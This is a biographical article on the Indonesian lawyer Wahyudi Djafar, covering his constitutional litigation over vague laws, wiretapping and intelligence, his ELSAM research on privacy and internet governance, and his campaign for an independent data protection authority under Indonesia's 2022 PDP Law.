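# Wahyudi Djafar: Indonesian human rights lawyer and data protection advocate

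## Legal training and early human rights work, to 2013

Wahyudi Djafar is an Indonesian human rights lawyer and researcher who writes on the rule of law, privacy and surveillance. He is best known for his part in the public debate that led to Law No. 27 of 2022, Indonesia's first general statute on personal data. During that debate he worked at ELSAM, a human rights organisation in Jakarta, as a researcher, then deputy director for research and later executive director. Before he wrote handbooks on privacy or argued for a data protection bill, he was a constitutional researcher and litigator who focused mostly on vague laws and how officials could use them.

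ELSAM (Lembaga Studi dan Advokasi Masyarakat, or the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy) dates from 1993, five years before the end of President Suharto's authoritarian New Order. Its staff do research, write policy papers, lobby the House of Representatives (Dewan Perwakilan Rakyat, or DPR) and go to court, sometimes for clients and sometimes with ELSAM itself as a party.

### Education and first posts

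Djafar earned his law degree (*Sarjana Hukum*) from Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta. According to the biographical note to an article he published in October 2010, he first worked as a researcher in the constitution and judiciary division of the Konsorsium Reformasi Hukum Nasional, a law reform consortium. By the time the article appeared, he had moved to Demos, a centre for democracy and human rights studies. His latest research there dealt with economic and social rights, and with the state of two basic freedoms after Constitutional Court rulings.

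He was also already practising law. He described himself as a public advocate, a lawyer who takes public interest cases, and belonged to the Public Interest Lawyer Network (PIL-Net). He was also an associate of a litigation network that defended the press. The note does not mention ELSAM, so he probably joined later, but his published biographies give no starting date. He was there by October 2012, when an interviewer introduced him as an ELSAM lawyer and researcher in the Asian Human Rights Commission's *Court's judgment on intel law reflects state's adherence* (2012).

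### The "deficit" of negara hukum

The 2010 article is about *negara hukum* (literally "law state"), the Indonesian idea of a state bound by law, which is close to the English "rule of law". Since a 2001 amendment, Article 1(3) of the 1945 Constitution has declared Indonesia to be a *negara hukum*, and Djafar asks whether that declaration still fits the country.

Djafar starts from the limitation of power. In his account, a working constitution sets in advance what each state body may do, so that people can predict how officials will treat them. He finds this idea in both European traditions that Indonesian jurists draw on. In Germany, Julius Stahl based the *Rechtsstaat* on basic rights, divided powers, administration according to statute, and administrative courts. In England, A. V. Dicey looked for the supremacy of law, equality before it, and due process. Djafar gives little weight to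 the differences because he thinks both traditions exist to protect human rights and dignity.

Djafar is much more critical of the market-liberal reading. Friedrich Hayek wanted law to be general, equal and certain. In Djafar's account, the World Bank then brought a version of that programme to countries leaving authoritarian rule by attaching conditions to its help with legal reform. In his view, this kind of certainty suits investors but does far less for people without capital or schooling, who face the same rules from a weaker position. Here he draws on critics of liberal law such as Jürgen Habermas and Roberto Unger.

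The article's most useful tool is the legal theorist Brian Tamanaha's distinction between three formal and three substantive versions of the rule of law. The thinnest is "rule by law", in which government uses law only as an instrument. Formal legality adds the requirement that rules be clear, public and not retroactive, and the third formal version adds democratic consent. The substantive versions add individual rights, then dignity and justice, then social welfare. On this scale, a government that always acts through statutes can still fall well short of a negara hukum.

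By that measure, Djafar finds the Indonesian constitution respectable on paper, because it guarantees rights, divides power and gives citizens a way to claim what it promises. His narrow complaint about the text is that Article 1(3) comes without criteria, which lets officials interpret it to suit themselves.

The "deficit" is mainly in practice. He describes bribery among police, prosecutors and courts, and corruption in lawmaking, citing criminal cases involving members of the DPR and a clause that disappeared from a bill during deliberation. He contrasts this with the treatment of the poor, such as an old woman who faced up to seven years in prison for taking kapok, a tree fibre. Between January and July 2010, PIL-Net handled at least 106 cases of farmers facing criminal charges in eight provinces, and police had shot three of the farmers. He also faults the legislature for using criminal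 penalties too readily. By his count, at least 100 statutes contained them, often worded so loosely that Indonesians call such provisions *pasal karet*, "rubber articles". He concludes that the people the law protects are those who hold political, economic or social power or are close to it.

The farmers' cases are good evidence that such prosecutions were common, but they come from a network of lawyers to which Djafar belonged and don't show how often farmers in general faced charges. He also claims that criminalisation was rising every year, but gives no yearly figures. He thinks a constitution should spell out the criteria of a negara hukum and that the state should uphold the principle continuously, but he doesn't explain how to achieve this and ends openly pessimistic. When the article appeared, however, he was already challenging in court one of the statutes he names as too punitive,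 the Plantation Law of 2004.

### Judicial review and the Plantation Law

In Indonesia, only the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute for violating the 1945 Constitution, a process called judicial review. No lower court hears the case first, and the decision cannot be appealed. The Supreme Court reviews lower rules, such as government regulations. Individual citizens, customary-law communities, legal bodies and state institutions may apply to the Constitutional Court if they consider that a statute harms their constitutional rights. A panel of three justices first examines the petition and advises the applicants on its weaknesses, and the applicants then submit a revised version. In a full examination, the Court also takes statements from the government and the House of Representatives (DPR) and hears experts. A provision found unconstitutional is no longer binding on anyone.

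Djafar handled many human rights cases, according to the speaker's biography for his undated Goethe-Institut talk, *Data Regulation Legislation in Indonesia*. Court records and press reports show that he was involved in at least three before 2013, and the Constitutional Court of Indonesia listed him as counsel again in a 2014 case.

In the Plantation Law case he acted for four men from areas where villagers and plantation companies disputed land. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Putusan Nomor 55/PUU-VIII/2010* lists him second among 24 lawyers, all from PIL-Net. Article 21 of the law prohibited damage to plantations, use of plantation land without permission, and "other acts" that disrupted the plantation business. Article 47 set penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 5 billion rupiah for deliberate violations, and half of each for negligent ones. The applicants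 had tried to recover or secure land through talks, complaints to public bodies and, in some cases, demonstrations. They argued that the wording was loose enough to make any such effort a crime, and that fear of prosecution kept them from defending their land.

Djafar put the constitutional point at a hearing on 1 November 2010, which the court's news service covered in the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *The Plantation Law Contradicts the Rule of Law State Principles* (2010). In a negara hukum, he told the justices, a rule has to meet several principles at once. The phrase about other disruptive acts applied to everyone, so it was general. But nobody could predict what it covered, and it failed on transparency and legality as well. This is the complaint about rubber articles from his article, turned into a ground for annulment. (The court's report at one point calls him "Wahyu Djafar",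 mixing him up with his co-counsel Wahyu Wagiman, a different lawyer who later became ELSAM's executive director. The photograph caption tells the two apart.)

The Court ruled for the applicants and declared both articles unconstitutional, as the Environmental Paper Network's *Forest communities celebrate at plantation law court victory* (2011) reported. Chief Justice Mahfud M.D. said that such land conflicts belonged in the civil courts or in mediation. Djafar was clearly one of the team's speakers, but the team was so large that it is hard to say how much he contributed to the result.

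### Privacy and the wiretapping case

Djafar had brought an earlier case on privacy, which had only patchy protection in Indonesian law. Lawyers commonly base the right to privacy on Article 28G(1) of the Constitution, which does not use the word but gives everyone a right to protection of their person, family, honour, dignity and property. Indonesia had no general statute on personal data and was still drafting its first when Djafar, then ELSAM's deputy director of research, gave his Goethe-Institut talk. Instead, it had rules for particular sectors. Provisions on wiretapping, for instance, were spread across the Telecommunications Law of 1999, the Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008 and the Narcotics Law of 2009, with differing procedures.

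The state may restrict the right to privacy, and human rights lawyers judge restrictions by a limitation test. A restriction must be provided for by law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. In Indonesia the test starts with Article 28J(2) of the Constitution, which first requires that any limit on a right be set by a statute, and passing a statute requires the DPR's agreement.

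Article 31(4) of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law left the procedure for interception to a government regulation, which the executive can issue without the DPR. Djafar was one of three applicants who challenged the article in case 5/PUU-VIII/2010, acting in his own name and not as counsel. The court's summary muddles the names and calls him only "Wahyudi", but Hukumonline's *Calls for a Wiretapping Law After MK Annuls an Article* identifies the three as Anggara, Supriyadi Widodo Eddyono and Wahyudi Djafar. They argued that interception invades private life and correspondence, that unclear rules invite abuse, and that a regulation was too weak an instrument to govern it.

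On 24 February 2011 the Court granted the petition in its entirety. According to its *Arrangement on Wiring by Government Regulation, Unconstitutional* (2011), the Court accepted that investigators of terrorism, corruption and drug crime often need to intercept communications, but reasoned that a government regulation, as an administrative instrument, cannot limit human rights. Indonesia had no standard rules on interception, and Hukumonline quotes Justice Akil Mochtar on the lack of clear instructions about warrants, limits and which officials had authority. The Court therefore went beyond the single paragraph under review and called for a special statute on interception in general, including the procedures for each authorised institution.

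The ruling was a clear legal win. In practice, it stopped the communications ministry from issuing its regulation but left the existing interception powers in the sector statutes unchanged. Only the DPR could pass the comprehensive law that the Court wanted.

### The Intelligence Law

The next surveillance dispute concerned a statute, which made it harder to win. The DPR approved the State Intelligence Law on 11 October 2011. On 5 January 2012, according to IFEX (2012), a network of free-expression groups, five organisations and 13 individuals asked the Constitutional Court to review the law. The organisations included ELSAM, the rights group Imparsial, the Indonesian Legal Aid Foundation and the Alliance of Independent Journalists. Sianipar (2012), in the Jakarta Globe, named Djafar as their coalition's coordinator, and he also spoke for the applicants in court.

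Djafar told the Asian Human Rights Commission that Indonesia needed an intelligence law because nobody had audited the State Intelligence Agency (Badan Intelijen Negara, or BIN) since the fall of the New Order, which had used the intelligence bodies for repression. The official fact-finding team on the violence of May 1998 had also recommended a law setting out the intelligence bodies' functions and limits. Civil society groups had written a policy paper and lobbied members of the DPR, who adopted few of their suggestions, and victims of past intelligence abuses had no say in the drafting. Djafar called the enactment rushed, although he also mentioned that the DPR had been discussing the bill in 2010 and 2011.

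The coalition objected to at least 17 provisions, including some definitions. Article 1(4) described threats by reference to "various aspects" of national life. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Judicial review of Act on Intelligence Entered Second Session* (2012), Djafar objected that this wording was vague and open to several interpretations, and that the law never properly defined national security. The coalition also challenged the broad category of intelligence secrets, the penalties for leaking them, BIN's authority to "dig" for information, and its special surveillance powers. At the second session, on 16 February 2012, Djafar presented a revised petition to a panel under Akil Mochtar, the justice who had explained the wiretapping ruling a year before. The revised petition included new examples of wiretapping in other countries and of leaks of intelligence information.

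The government answered that such fears were out of place under a democratic system, and in October 2012 the Court rejected the petition. The powers it upheld included BIN's authority to make recommendations about foreign persons and institutions, which the justices hoped would help prevent harm to national security (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *Court Rejected Judicial Review of Act on State Intelligence*, 2012). The Jakarta Post (2012) also reported the argument that the law restrained BIN, which could no longer arrest people itself and now had to work with the police and other authorities. In the same report, the director of the Jakarta Legal Aid Institute hoped that the government would not abuse the law. The report described Djafar as far less optimistic.

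Two weeks later he objected to the judgment in the interview with the Asian Human Rights Commission. He said the Court had compared one rule of the statute with another and had not really answered the applicants. On surveillance, he said, it had "forgotten" its own wiretapping decision and relied on older rulings about the anti-corruption commission to support the point that the state may limit the right to privacy. He also said the Court had based its reasoning on Article 28F, on the right to information, when the relevant guarantee was Article 28G.

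The point about Article 28F seems strong, since a citizen's right to obtain information has little bearing on when an agency may listen to a citizen's calls. The charge of inconsistency is less clear-cut. The applicants won in 2011 because Article 31(4) left the rules on interception to a regulation. BIN's powers were set out in a statute, which met the formal requirement of Article 28J(2), so the coalition had to persuade the justices that the statute was too vague or went too far. Djafar could still cite the earlier ruling's call for detailed and uniform rules, which was part of the court's reasoning but not its ground for striking down Article 31(4).

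The government maintained that the Intelligence Law was in keeping with the rule of law because it created rules and oversight. Djafar replied that a law with such contents showed adherence to "rule by law", the thinnest version on the scale he had used in 2010, in which a state meets the formal requirements and neglects the rest. He saw the same security-minded approach in the Law on Social Conflict and in the bills on social organisations and national security then under discussion. He complained that DPR members spent their debates on wording and had no standard for testing a bill against human rights, and he wanted them to draw one up and apply it to every draft.

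The coalition planned to publish a critique of the Intelligence Law judgment and to monitor the law's implementing regulations and the creation of an oversight subcommission in the DPR. Djafar also thought a second petition against the surveillance provisions was quite possible, because the Constitutional Court Law allows a new review if the applicants bring different constitutional arguments.

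## Research on privacy and the internet at ELSAM, 2014 to 2020

Four months after the Intelligence Law judgment, Djafar (2013) published an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, *Protecting privacy rights from wiretapping*. He traced the calls for harmonised interception rules back to the Constitutional Court's 2011 ruling. The debate had intensified because law enforcement agencies were wiretapping heavily to uncover organised and cross-border crime. Over the following years, his research widened from state interception of particular people's communications to the routine collection of data about almost everyone.

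Only part of his rise within ELSAM can be dated. In the newspaper byline he is a researcher and human rights advocate. A 2013 ELSAM study that he co-wrote lists him among the general staff for 2013 to 2015. ELSAM then had two deputy directors, but research came under a bureau head. He had become deputy director for research by 21 February 2019, when Indonesia at Melbourne introduced him by that title on *Talking Indonesia*, a University of Melbourne podcast. In an account of a warning he gave two months earlier, he is described only as a researcher, which could also describe a deputy director. The student journalist Wikanatha also called him deputy director for research in an undated report on a data protection discussion, where Djafar spoke alongside Meutya Hafid, chair of the DPR's Commission I.

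He was also active abroad. The biography for Djafar's Goethe-Institut talk mentions the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations forum where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. It also mentions the Global Conference on Cyberspace, a series of government-led meetings that began in London in 2011. The biography gives no years or roles for either, so his contributions are unclear.

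### Human rights in internet governance

The 2013 study helps explain why a human rights organisation would want a seat at such meetings. Saptaningrum and Djafar (2013), in *Tata Kelola Internet yang Berbasis Hak* ("Rights-Based Internet Governance"), start from a mismatch. Indonesia had about 63 million internet users at the end of 2012, roughly a quarter of the population, but in their view no constructive policy for governing the internet. Instead, lawmakers and officials were producing more and more rules to control it. (Indriaswati Saptaningrum, the first author, was ELSAM's executive director.)

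They argue that the internet extends an existing freedom and needs no new right. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already protects expression through any medium, so a restriction online has to pass the same limitation test as a restriction on a newspaper. They trace this idea through the reports of the UN Special Rapporteurs on freedom of expression. Abid Hussain, who held the post around 2000, accepted that online racism and incitement were real problems and that the law applied to the internet, but he objected to controls that were too broad or vague. One of his examples was a 1996 law in Myanmar that set prison terms of 5 to 15 years for importing or owning certain computers, especially networked ones.

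Governments had also discussed the internet at UN summits, where human rights got little attention. Drawing on a later rapporteur's 2006 report, Saptaningrum and Djafar partly blamed the organiser, the International Telecommunication Union, for giving the subject so little room. Civil society groups therefore discussed human rights at their own parallel events. The Internet Governance Forum let these groups join the main discussion. In 2010 the UN General Assembly extended the forum's mandate by five years and asked for better participation from developing countries. Saptaningrum and Djafar saw this as an opportunity and wanted rights groups to keep refining their proposals at least until the next review in 2015.

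The Indonesian part of the study describes two website filters. The communications ministry ran Trust Positive, which compiled a blacklist of websites that officials considered pornographic or contrary to national morals and sent it to internet providers for blocking. An association of internet cafés had started the other filter, Nawala. Both relied on keywords and sometimes blocked the wrong sites. The Pornography Law of 2008 allowed the government to block sites but did not specify which body should do it or how. Frank La Rue, the rapporteur at the time, considered blocking justifiable only with sufficiently strong national law and safeguards against abuse, including review by an independent court or similar body. Indonesia had neither a detailed procedure nor an independent body for blocking. The study also calls the statutory definition of pornography elastic, a complaint Djafar had made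 earlier about other "rubber articles".

Internet users also faced prosecution under the Electronic Information and Transactions Law and the Criminal Code. A court in Ciamis, West Java, sentenced Sebastian Joe to four years in prison for a Facebook status that it considered blasphemous. Bloggers and civil society groups had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the online defamation clause, but the Court refused, reasoning that the Criminal Code's offences could not be applied to insults on the internet. The study collects several such cases but does not estimate how common they were.

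The study's list of current problems has only about a page on privacy, compared with more than three on blocking. Hospitals, civil registries, banks and telecoms companies were digitising their records. Businesses traded personal data for use in marketing, and people received text message advertisements from unknown numbers. Most people found this a nuisance, but the authorities had few legal tools to stop it. Companies could also study consumers' behaviour using data from internet providers, and Indonesia had no data retention rule for those who stored such information.

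The paper attributes much of this to missing legislation, but none of its four recommendations is for a data protection statute. It recommends broad public discussion, coordination among government bodies beyond the communications ministry, a review of existing policies that threaten rights, and the use of human rights standards in new ones. In 2013, then, data protection was still one of many internet policy concerns.

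### Deriving online privacy from human rights law

In 2014 ELSAM published a privacy handbook by Djafar and Asep Komarudin, *Perlindungan Hak Atas Privasi di Internet: Beberapa Penjelasan Kunci* ("Protection of the Right to Privacy on the Internet: Some Key Explanations").

Human rights lawyers usually derive the right to privacy online from texts older than the internet. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy, family, home and correspondence. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this a treaty obligation, which binds Indonesia. In General Comment No. 16 of 1988, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted Article 17 to mean that states must regulate by law how public and private bodies gather and hold personal information on computers. It added that people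 should be able to find out what data these bodies store about them and why, and to ask for correction or deletion. The Committee was writing about 1980s data banks, but its reasoning also applies to social networks.

Djafar already knew this material. The bibliography of his 2013 study with Saptaningrum includes General Comment No. 16 and *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) by the American scholar Alan Westin, who understood privacy as a person's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them.

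This derivation shifts a litigator's work from the courtroom towards the DPR. In a wiretapping case, the applicant wants the state to stop doing something, and the Constitutional Court can help by striking down a provision. Protection against data traders requires legislation, because the state has to write rules for private companies and enforce them, and a court can't do that by annulling a statute.

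Privacy can also conflict with other human rights, such as public access to information. In November 2015 Djafar published a study of this conflict, *Menyeimbangkan Hak* ("Balancing Rights"), with the Institute for Criminal Justice Reform. His co-authors were Anggara and Supriyadi Widodo Eddyono, his fellow applicants in the wiretapping case.

### Personal data and the people who control it

Djafar wrote his second handbook, the ELSAM policy brief *Perlindungan Data Pribadi: Konsep, Instrumen, dan Prinsipnya* ("Personal Data Protection: Concepts, Instruments and Principles"), with M. Jodi Santoso. Wardhono, Badrawani and colleagues date it to 2019 in *Pelindungan Data Pribadi di Bank Indonesia dan Lembaga Jasa Keuangan* (2024), a working paper from Indonesia's central bank. They cite it when arguing that countries need data protection to give effect to the right to privacy in Article 12 of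 the Universal Declaration.

Personal data, the basic concept in this field, is information about a person who is identified or can be identified from it. The PDP Law of 2022 (DPR, 2022) covers identification from one piece of information alone or in combination with others, directly or indirectly, and in electronic or non-electronic systems. Combination matters most in practice. A date of birth fits thousands of people, but together with a sex, a village and an occupation it may fit only one, so a company can't take its records outside the law just by deleting the names.

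Most of the duties fall on the data controller, which the law defines as a person, public body or international organisation that determines, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. If a hospital hires a company to store patient files, the hospital remains the controller even though the company holds the data, because the company acts on the hospital's instructions.

The statute describes data protection as a way to guarantee the constitutional rights of the "data subject", the person whom the data concern. In 2019 Djafar likewise treated data protection as a constitutional right under Article 28G(1), and a data protection statute as a way for Indonesia to carry out the Covenant. Because this framing was common, the similarity is little evidence of who persuaded whom.

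The main model for Indonesia's bill was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller needs a lawful basis for processing data, such as consent, and must be open about the processing. It may collect data only for a specified purpose and may not later use them for an incompatible one. It should collect no more than that purpose requires, keep the data accurate and secure, and delete or anonymise them once it no longer needs them. It must also be able to show that it complies, so a person who suspects misuse does not bear the whole burden of proving it.

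The copy of the PDP Bill from the DPR (2020) gives people the right to claim damages for violations involving their data, to obtain their data in a commonly used format, and to transfer them to another controller. An undated draft from Hukumonline has almost the same wording, and also lets people delay or restrict processing in proportion to its purpose.

Two of these rights had obvious weaknesses. The bill tied damages to the "provisions of laws and regulations" but did not set out how to claim them. People could transfer their data only if the two systems could communicate securely, so a controller with an incompatible system could easily refuse. Both drafts also called the individual the "owner" of the data, while the final law uses "subject". "Subject" fits a human rights approach better, because an owner can sell a thing outright, but a person keeps the right to privacy even after the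 data have changed hands.

### Explaining the bill, and who cites the handbooks

Djafar's Goethe-Institut talk, part of the Digital Discourses series, covered the state of the drafting process and the data protection concepts the drafters had considered. The description of the talk doesn't list those concepts or include his opinion of them.

On 26 August 2019 he returned to Gadjah Mada University, where he had studied law, for a public lecture on the legal challenges of big data analysis. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Unduh Materi Kuliah Umum* (2019) lists his paper, *Hukum Perlindungan Data Pribadi di Indonesia* ("Personal Data Protection Law in Indonesia"), among the lecture materials. According to its subtitle, the paper surveys the legal landscape and argues for reform. The other papers covered competition law, the university's values, and the ethics of big data in personalised medicine,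 so the organisers apparently saw data protection as part of a larger change rather than a specialism for human rights lawyers.

Students and officials have continued to use his work. *Implementasi Prinsip Privacy by Design dalam Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (Al Faruq, 2026), a Gadjah Mada thesis on Jakarta's electronic licensing service, lists the 2014 handbook and another ELSAM text on data protection by Djafar and others. *Analisis Hukum Pajak dan Ekonomika Terhadap Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (Brotoatmodjo, 2023), a thesis on tax law and economics from the same university, lists the lecture paper. The Bank Indonesia paper is perhaps more interesting because it was written to work out rules for a regulator, although the views in it are its writers' own and not the bank's.

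All three works appeared after the PDP Law. They are decent evidence that the handbooks became standard references on the subject, at least for some readers, but not that anyone used the handbooks to draft the law.

### Voter data and the 2019 elections

In December 2018, ELSAM warned that misuse of personal data and microtargeting could affect the result of the April 2019 legislative and presidential elections. In microtargeting, a campaign sorts voters by what it knows about them and sends each group a different message. According to Privacy International's *Researchers warn that data misuse could sway Indonesian general elections*, Djafar pointed to Kenya, where he said the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had sent voters tailored text messages to promote ethnic division. He thought the risk in Indonesia was especially high because 130 million of its 132 million internet users were active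 on social media.

That figure supports a narrower point than the one Djafar made, because it shows how many people a campaign could reach and how much data the platforms probably held, but not how much of that data Indonesian parties could obtain or whether they had the skill to use it. Similarly, the Kenyan example shows what a consultancy tried to do, but not whether such messages change votes. Still, Djafar was warning about a risk, and a country doesn't need proof that an election was manipulated before it regulates the trade in voters' data.

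Two months later, the political scientist Dave McRae interviewed him for the podcast Talking Indonesia. According to Indonesia at Melbourne's summary, McRae asked how parties and candidates were using big data to target their campaigns, and whether any laws protected citizens' personal data. The podcast's introduction described the collection and use of such data as "largely unregulated", unlike in several neighbouring countries, and said the law civil society groups were demanding would not be in place before the vote.

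Indonesia also had no data protection authority, according to Privacy International's *State of Privacy Indonesia* (2019), a survey that ELSAM helped to produce. A 2016 communications ministry regulation and the 2017 Law on General Elections did apply, but the Network for Democracy and Electoral Integrity and other organisations considered them inadequate.

A hypothetical case shows what a general data protection law would have changed. A political party buys a shop's customer list, matches the phone numbers to social media profiles, guesses each person's religion and sends different messages to different groups. Under such a law, the shop would be the controller of its sales records. The party would also become a controller once it decided to use the list for campaigning, and would have to justify that use itself.

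It would struggle to do so under principles like those of the GDPR. The customers gave their numbers to a shop, probably for discounts or deliveries, and political persuasion is a different purpose. They would not know the party had profiled them unless it told them. Guessing their religion goes well beyond what the party needs to send out an election programme, and the GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveal religious beliefs or political opinions. A voter who found out could ask the party to restrict the processing and could claim damages. But most voters would never find out, so a data protection authority with the power to investigate probably matters more here than individual rights.

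Such a law would still have allowed a good deal of targeting. A party could have sent tailored messages to supporters who had agreed to receive them, or chosen its slogans using statistics that identified nobody. It could also have misled people with messages based on no personal data, which Indonesia would have needed to address through its election law.

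## Executive director during the campaign for a data protection law

Indonesia had no general data protection law during the 2019 elections. In January 2020, President Joko Widodo submitted the PDP Bill to the DPR and assigned three ministers to negotiate it. The DPR gave the bill to Commission I, which also deals with defence, foreign affairs and intelligence. Djafar followed the negotiations first as a researcher and then as ELSAM's executive director.

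The public record does not give the date of his appointment. In late July 2020 he pointed out that Indonesia's rules on personal data were scattered across at least 33 laws, and The Jakarta Post's *More public-private talks needed to ensure effective data protection enforcement* (2020) describes him as an ELSAM researcher. The news site VOI quoted him as executive director on 29 July 2021. He probably took over during those twelve months, while the talks on the bill were running into serious trouble.

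### The coalition and the hearings

ELSAM campaigned for the bill as part of the Personal Data Protection Advocacy Coalition (Koalisi Advokasi Pelindungan Data Pribadi, KA-PDP). Imparsial's *Kembali muncul desakan agar pemerintah DPR sahkan RUU perlindungan data pribadi* lists 29 members as of March 2022. Some, such as SAFEnet, worked on digital rights. Others were legal aid offices, journalists' unions, Indonesia Corruption Watch, the election group Perludem, an environmental law centre and a child protection centre at the University of Indonesia. Imparsial and other partners of ELSAM from the Intelligence Law case were also members.

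According to a document from the national planning agency, Bappenas, the coalition had been active since drafting began in 2016. It pressed for the bill's passage, advised the drafters on key issues and submitted an alternative "problem inventory list". In Indonesian lawmaking, each party faction in the DPR lists, clause by clause, what it wants to keep, change or delete in a bill, and the negotiators then work through the numbered entries. With its own list, the coalition could offer lawmakers finished wording in the format they were already using.

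It is unclear whether ELSAM also testified. None of the five experts who spoke at a Commission I hearing on 1 July 2020 came from ELSAM, according to minutes from the DPR (2024). The commission's deputy chairman said at a later meeting that it had also heard from NGOs and associations that month, but he did not name them (DPR, 2020).

The experts disagreed with one another, and partly with Djafar's approach. Edmon Makarim treated personal data much like property. He told the lawmakers that if he photographed them, the pictures would be on his phone, but the faces would still belong to them. Djafar's handbooks derived data protection from the constitutional right to privacy. Agus Sudibyo, who spoke about the media, supported the GDPR as a model but warned about its side effects. He said Google and Facebook had the money and staff to comply at once, while many European companies were unprepared.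 He feared that Indonesian media companies and small businesses would be unprepared too.

At a meeting on 1 September 2020, all nine DPR factions agreed to deliberate the bill, and Commission I and the government formed a joint working committee (DPR, 2020). The committee's work then stalled over who should enforce the law.

### The dispute over the authority

Article 58 of the government's draft made "the minister", in practice the communications minister, responsible for carrying out data protection and left the details to a government regulation. Most factions wanted an independent data protection authority instead.

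The minutes of 6 April 2021 show that this question affected more than the last chapter of the bill (DPR, 2021). In January, the committee had stopped at the right to have one's data transferred to another controller. Nobody opposed the right, but Bobby Adhityo Rizaldi of the Golkar party asked whether a letter or phone call would be enough to exercise it, and whether a hospital would have to hand over the full medical file or only a summary. The committee could not sensibly finish the clauses on rights and duties until it knew who would write those rules. The government's chief negotiator agreed that Article 58 was the key.

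That negotiator was Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, a director general at the communications ministry. He argued that the ministry was already doing the work, as two of its directorates handled data breaches and it had sent an official to Malaysia over a cross-border case. Its record was weak because the existing law gave it little power. When the online marketplace Tokopedia had a data leak, the ministry could only send a warning letter, since no statute provided for fines.

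He also said that if people were going to blame the government for every breach, it should have the power to deal with breaches, and that the DPR could summon it at any time. He worried that the authority would need investigators and forensic specialists, because he thought most of Indonesia's existing commissions had no proper operational staff. A body as powerful as the Corruption Eradication Commission could do the job, but it would be expensive.

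The factions' main answer was that the law would bind the government too, and that a ministry would be too powerful if it wrote and enforced the rules while holding huge quantities of data itself. Sukamta, of the Islamic party PKS, counted 34 ministries, besides the other state agencies, and expected the state to be among the largest data controllers in the country. Christina Aryani of Golkar pointed out that Singapore, whose ministry-based model the government liked, exempted public bodies from its law. Rizaldi concluded that the government's design would be acceptable if Indonesia also exempted them, but that the committee could not take the law's scope from the GDPR and its supervisor from Singapore.

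Differences in rank made the problem worse. Pangerapan had mentioned that an "echelon III" official, below the level of director, currently dealt with breaches. The session's chairman, Abdul Kharis Almasyhari, asked how such an official could reprimand one in echelon I, citing the head of the civil registry, who held data on the entire population and was in the room. Others described a government that polices itself with the Indonesian saying *jeruk makan jeruk*, "oranges eating oranges".

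Two days later Pangerapan made a new argument. According to the DPR's *Risalah Rapat Panitia Kerja RUU tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi (PDP)* (2021), he said that Indonesia already had checks and balances, because the DPR could question ministers and the Ombudsman watched over public services. He said that if a breach happened inside the government, the ministry would investigate the unit that managed the data and its data protection officer rather than the whole institution, so no minister would have to confront another.

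This answers the objection about rank only in part. A data unit gets its budget and orders from above, so if the minister refused to pay for security, an inquiry into the unit would miss the cause. On oversight by the DPR, Sukamta had already said at the previous meeting that lawmakers could question an official for two hours, but supervision had to go on around the clock. The government's point about the Tokopedia case is better because it shows that the ministry's poor record came at least partly from the fact that it lacked powers any supervisor would have needed. But the case concerns a private company, and the factions were mostly worried about public bodies.

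Meanwhile, the government's text had moved away from them. The version that Pangerapan read out on 6 April required supervision to be "professional and independent" and gave the minister an advisory committee with members from universities, the professions and civil society. The version of 8 April replaced "independent" with "accountable" and removed the committee.

The DPR's team put forward a full counter-draft that provided for a Personal Data Protection Authority, free from government influence but answerable to the President. The authority would have nine or eleven members serving five-year terms. A selection panel would propose three candidates for each seat, the DPR would choose among them after public hearings, and the President would appoint those chosen. The authority could inspect a controller's office without notice, impose administrative sanctions on companies and government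 bodies, and mediate claims for damages. It had to be set up within two years of the law's promulgation.

The counter-draft was clearly rushed. It barred members of the authority from owning or running broadcasters, a clause the chairman admitted was a copy-and-paste error and immediately struck out. It also let the President set the authority's functions and powers by decree, even though the draft already listed them at length. Because the DPR would choose the members, political parties would have had a large say in a body meant to be independent of politics. Still, fixed terms and a ban on party ties would have given the authority far more protection than a unit inside a ministry would have had.

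The meeting ended without agreement. Sturman Panjaitan, a retired general in the governing party PDI-P, complained that even the Job Creation Law, which had affected 73 other statutes, had not been this difficult. Rosyid (2021) reported on 1 July, in *Pemerintah Dinilai Tak Konsisten, RUU PDP Terancam 'Deadlock'*, that further closed sessions had also failed. Almasyhari accused the government's team of going back on an understanding about the institution and said the next step depended on the government's good faith.

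### Djafar's case for independence

Like the factions, Djafar wanted an independent authority mainly because it would supervise public bodies as well as private companies, as he told a discussion covered by the news agency ANTARA. His second reason was that independent supervision would help Indonesia's law count as equivalent to those of other countries. The European Commission considers such supervision when it decides whether personal data may flow freely from the EU to another country.

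Other speakers at the discussion described how much an authority's independence would require. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now listed five conditions from Article 52 of the GDPR: freedom from outside influence, no conflicts of interest, sufficient resources, competent staff and control over its own funds. Sih Yuliana Wahyuningtyas, a legal scholar who had also spoken at the DPR's hearing in July 2020, said a statute alone would not solve difficulties such as funding and coordination with existing institutions. She also thought an authority should not develop apps that process people's data, because it would then be supervising itself.

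In a July 2021 interview with ANTARA, published by VOI, Djafar explained how a data protection authority would help victims of a leak. He said that no leak in Indonesia had ever ended with a credible public account of how it was resolved. He added that when millions of records appear online, a victim who sues over lost money has to prove that their own data were among them and that the leak caused the loss. An authority could carry out a forensic investigation, confirm whose data had leaked and give the court evidence.

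This would help to fill the gap in the bill's right to damages. But on its own it is a stronger argument for a capable authority than for an independent one, because a well-staffed ministry could also examine a marketplace's servers. Independence becomes essential when the defendant is the state, because the ministry would then be collecting evidence against its own government. Djafar said that the DPR and the ministry ought to be able to find common ground.

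Change had some support inside the DPR's own research service. Doly (2021), in *Pembentukan Lembaga Pengawas Pelindungan Data Pribadi dalam Perspektif Pembentukan Lembaga Negara Baru*, connected Indonesia's weak data protection with its scattered rules, which left supervision to separate sectors. That is a good reason to have a single supervisor across all sectors, though it does not settle where to place it.

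### Leaks from public bodies

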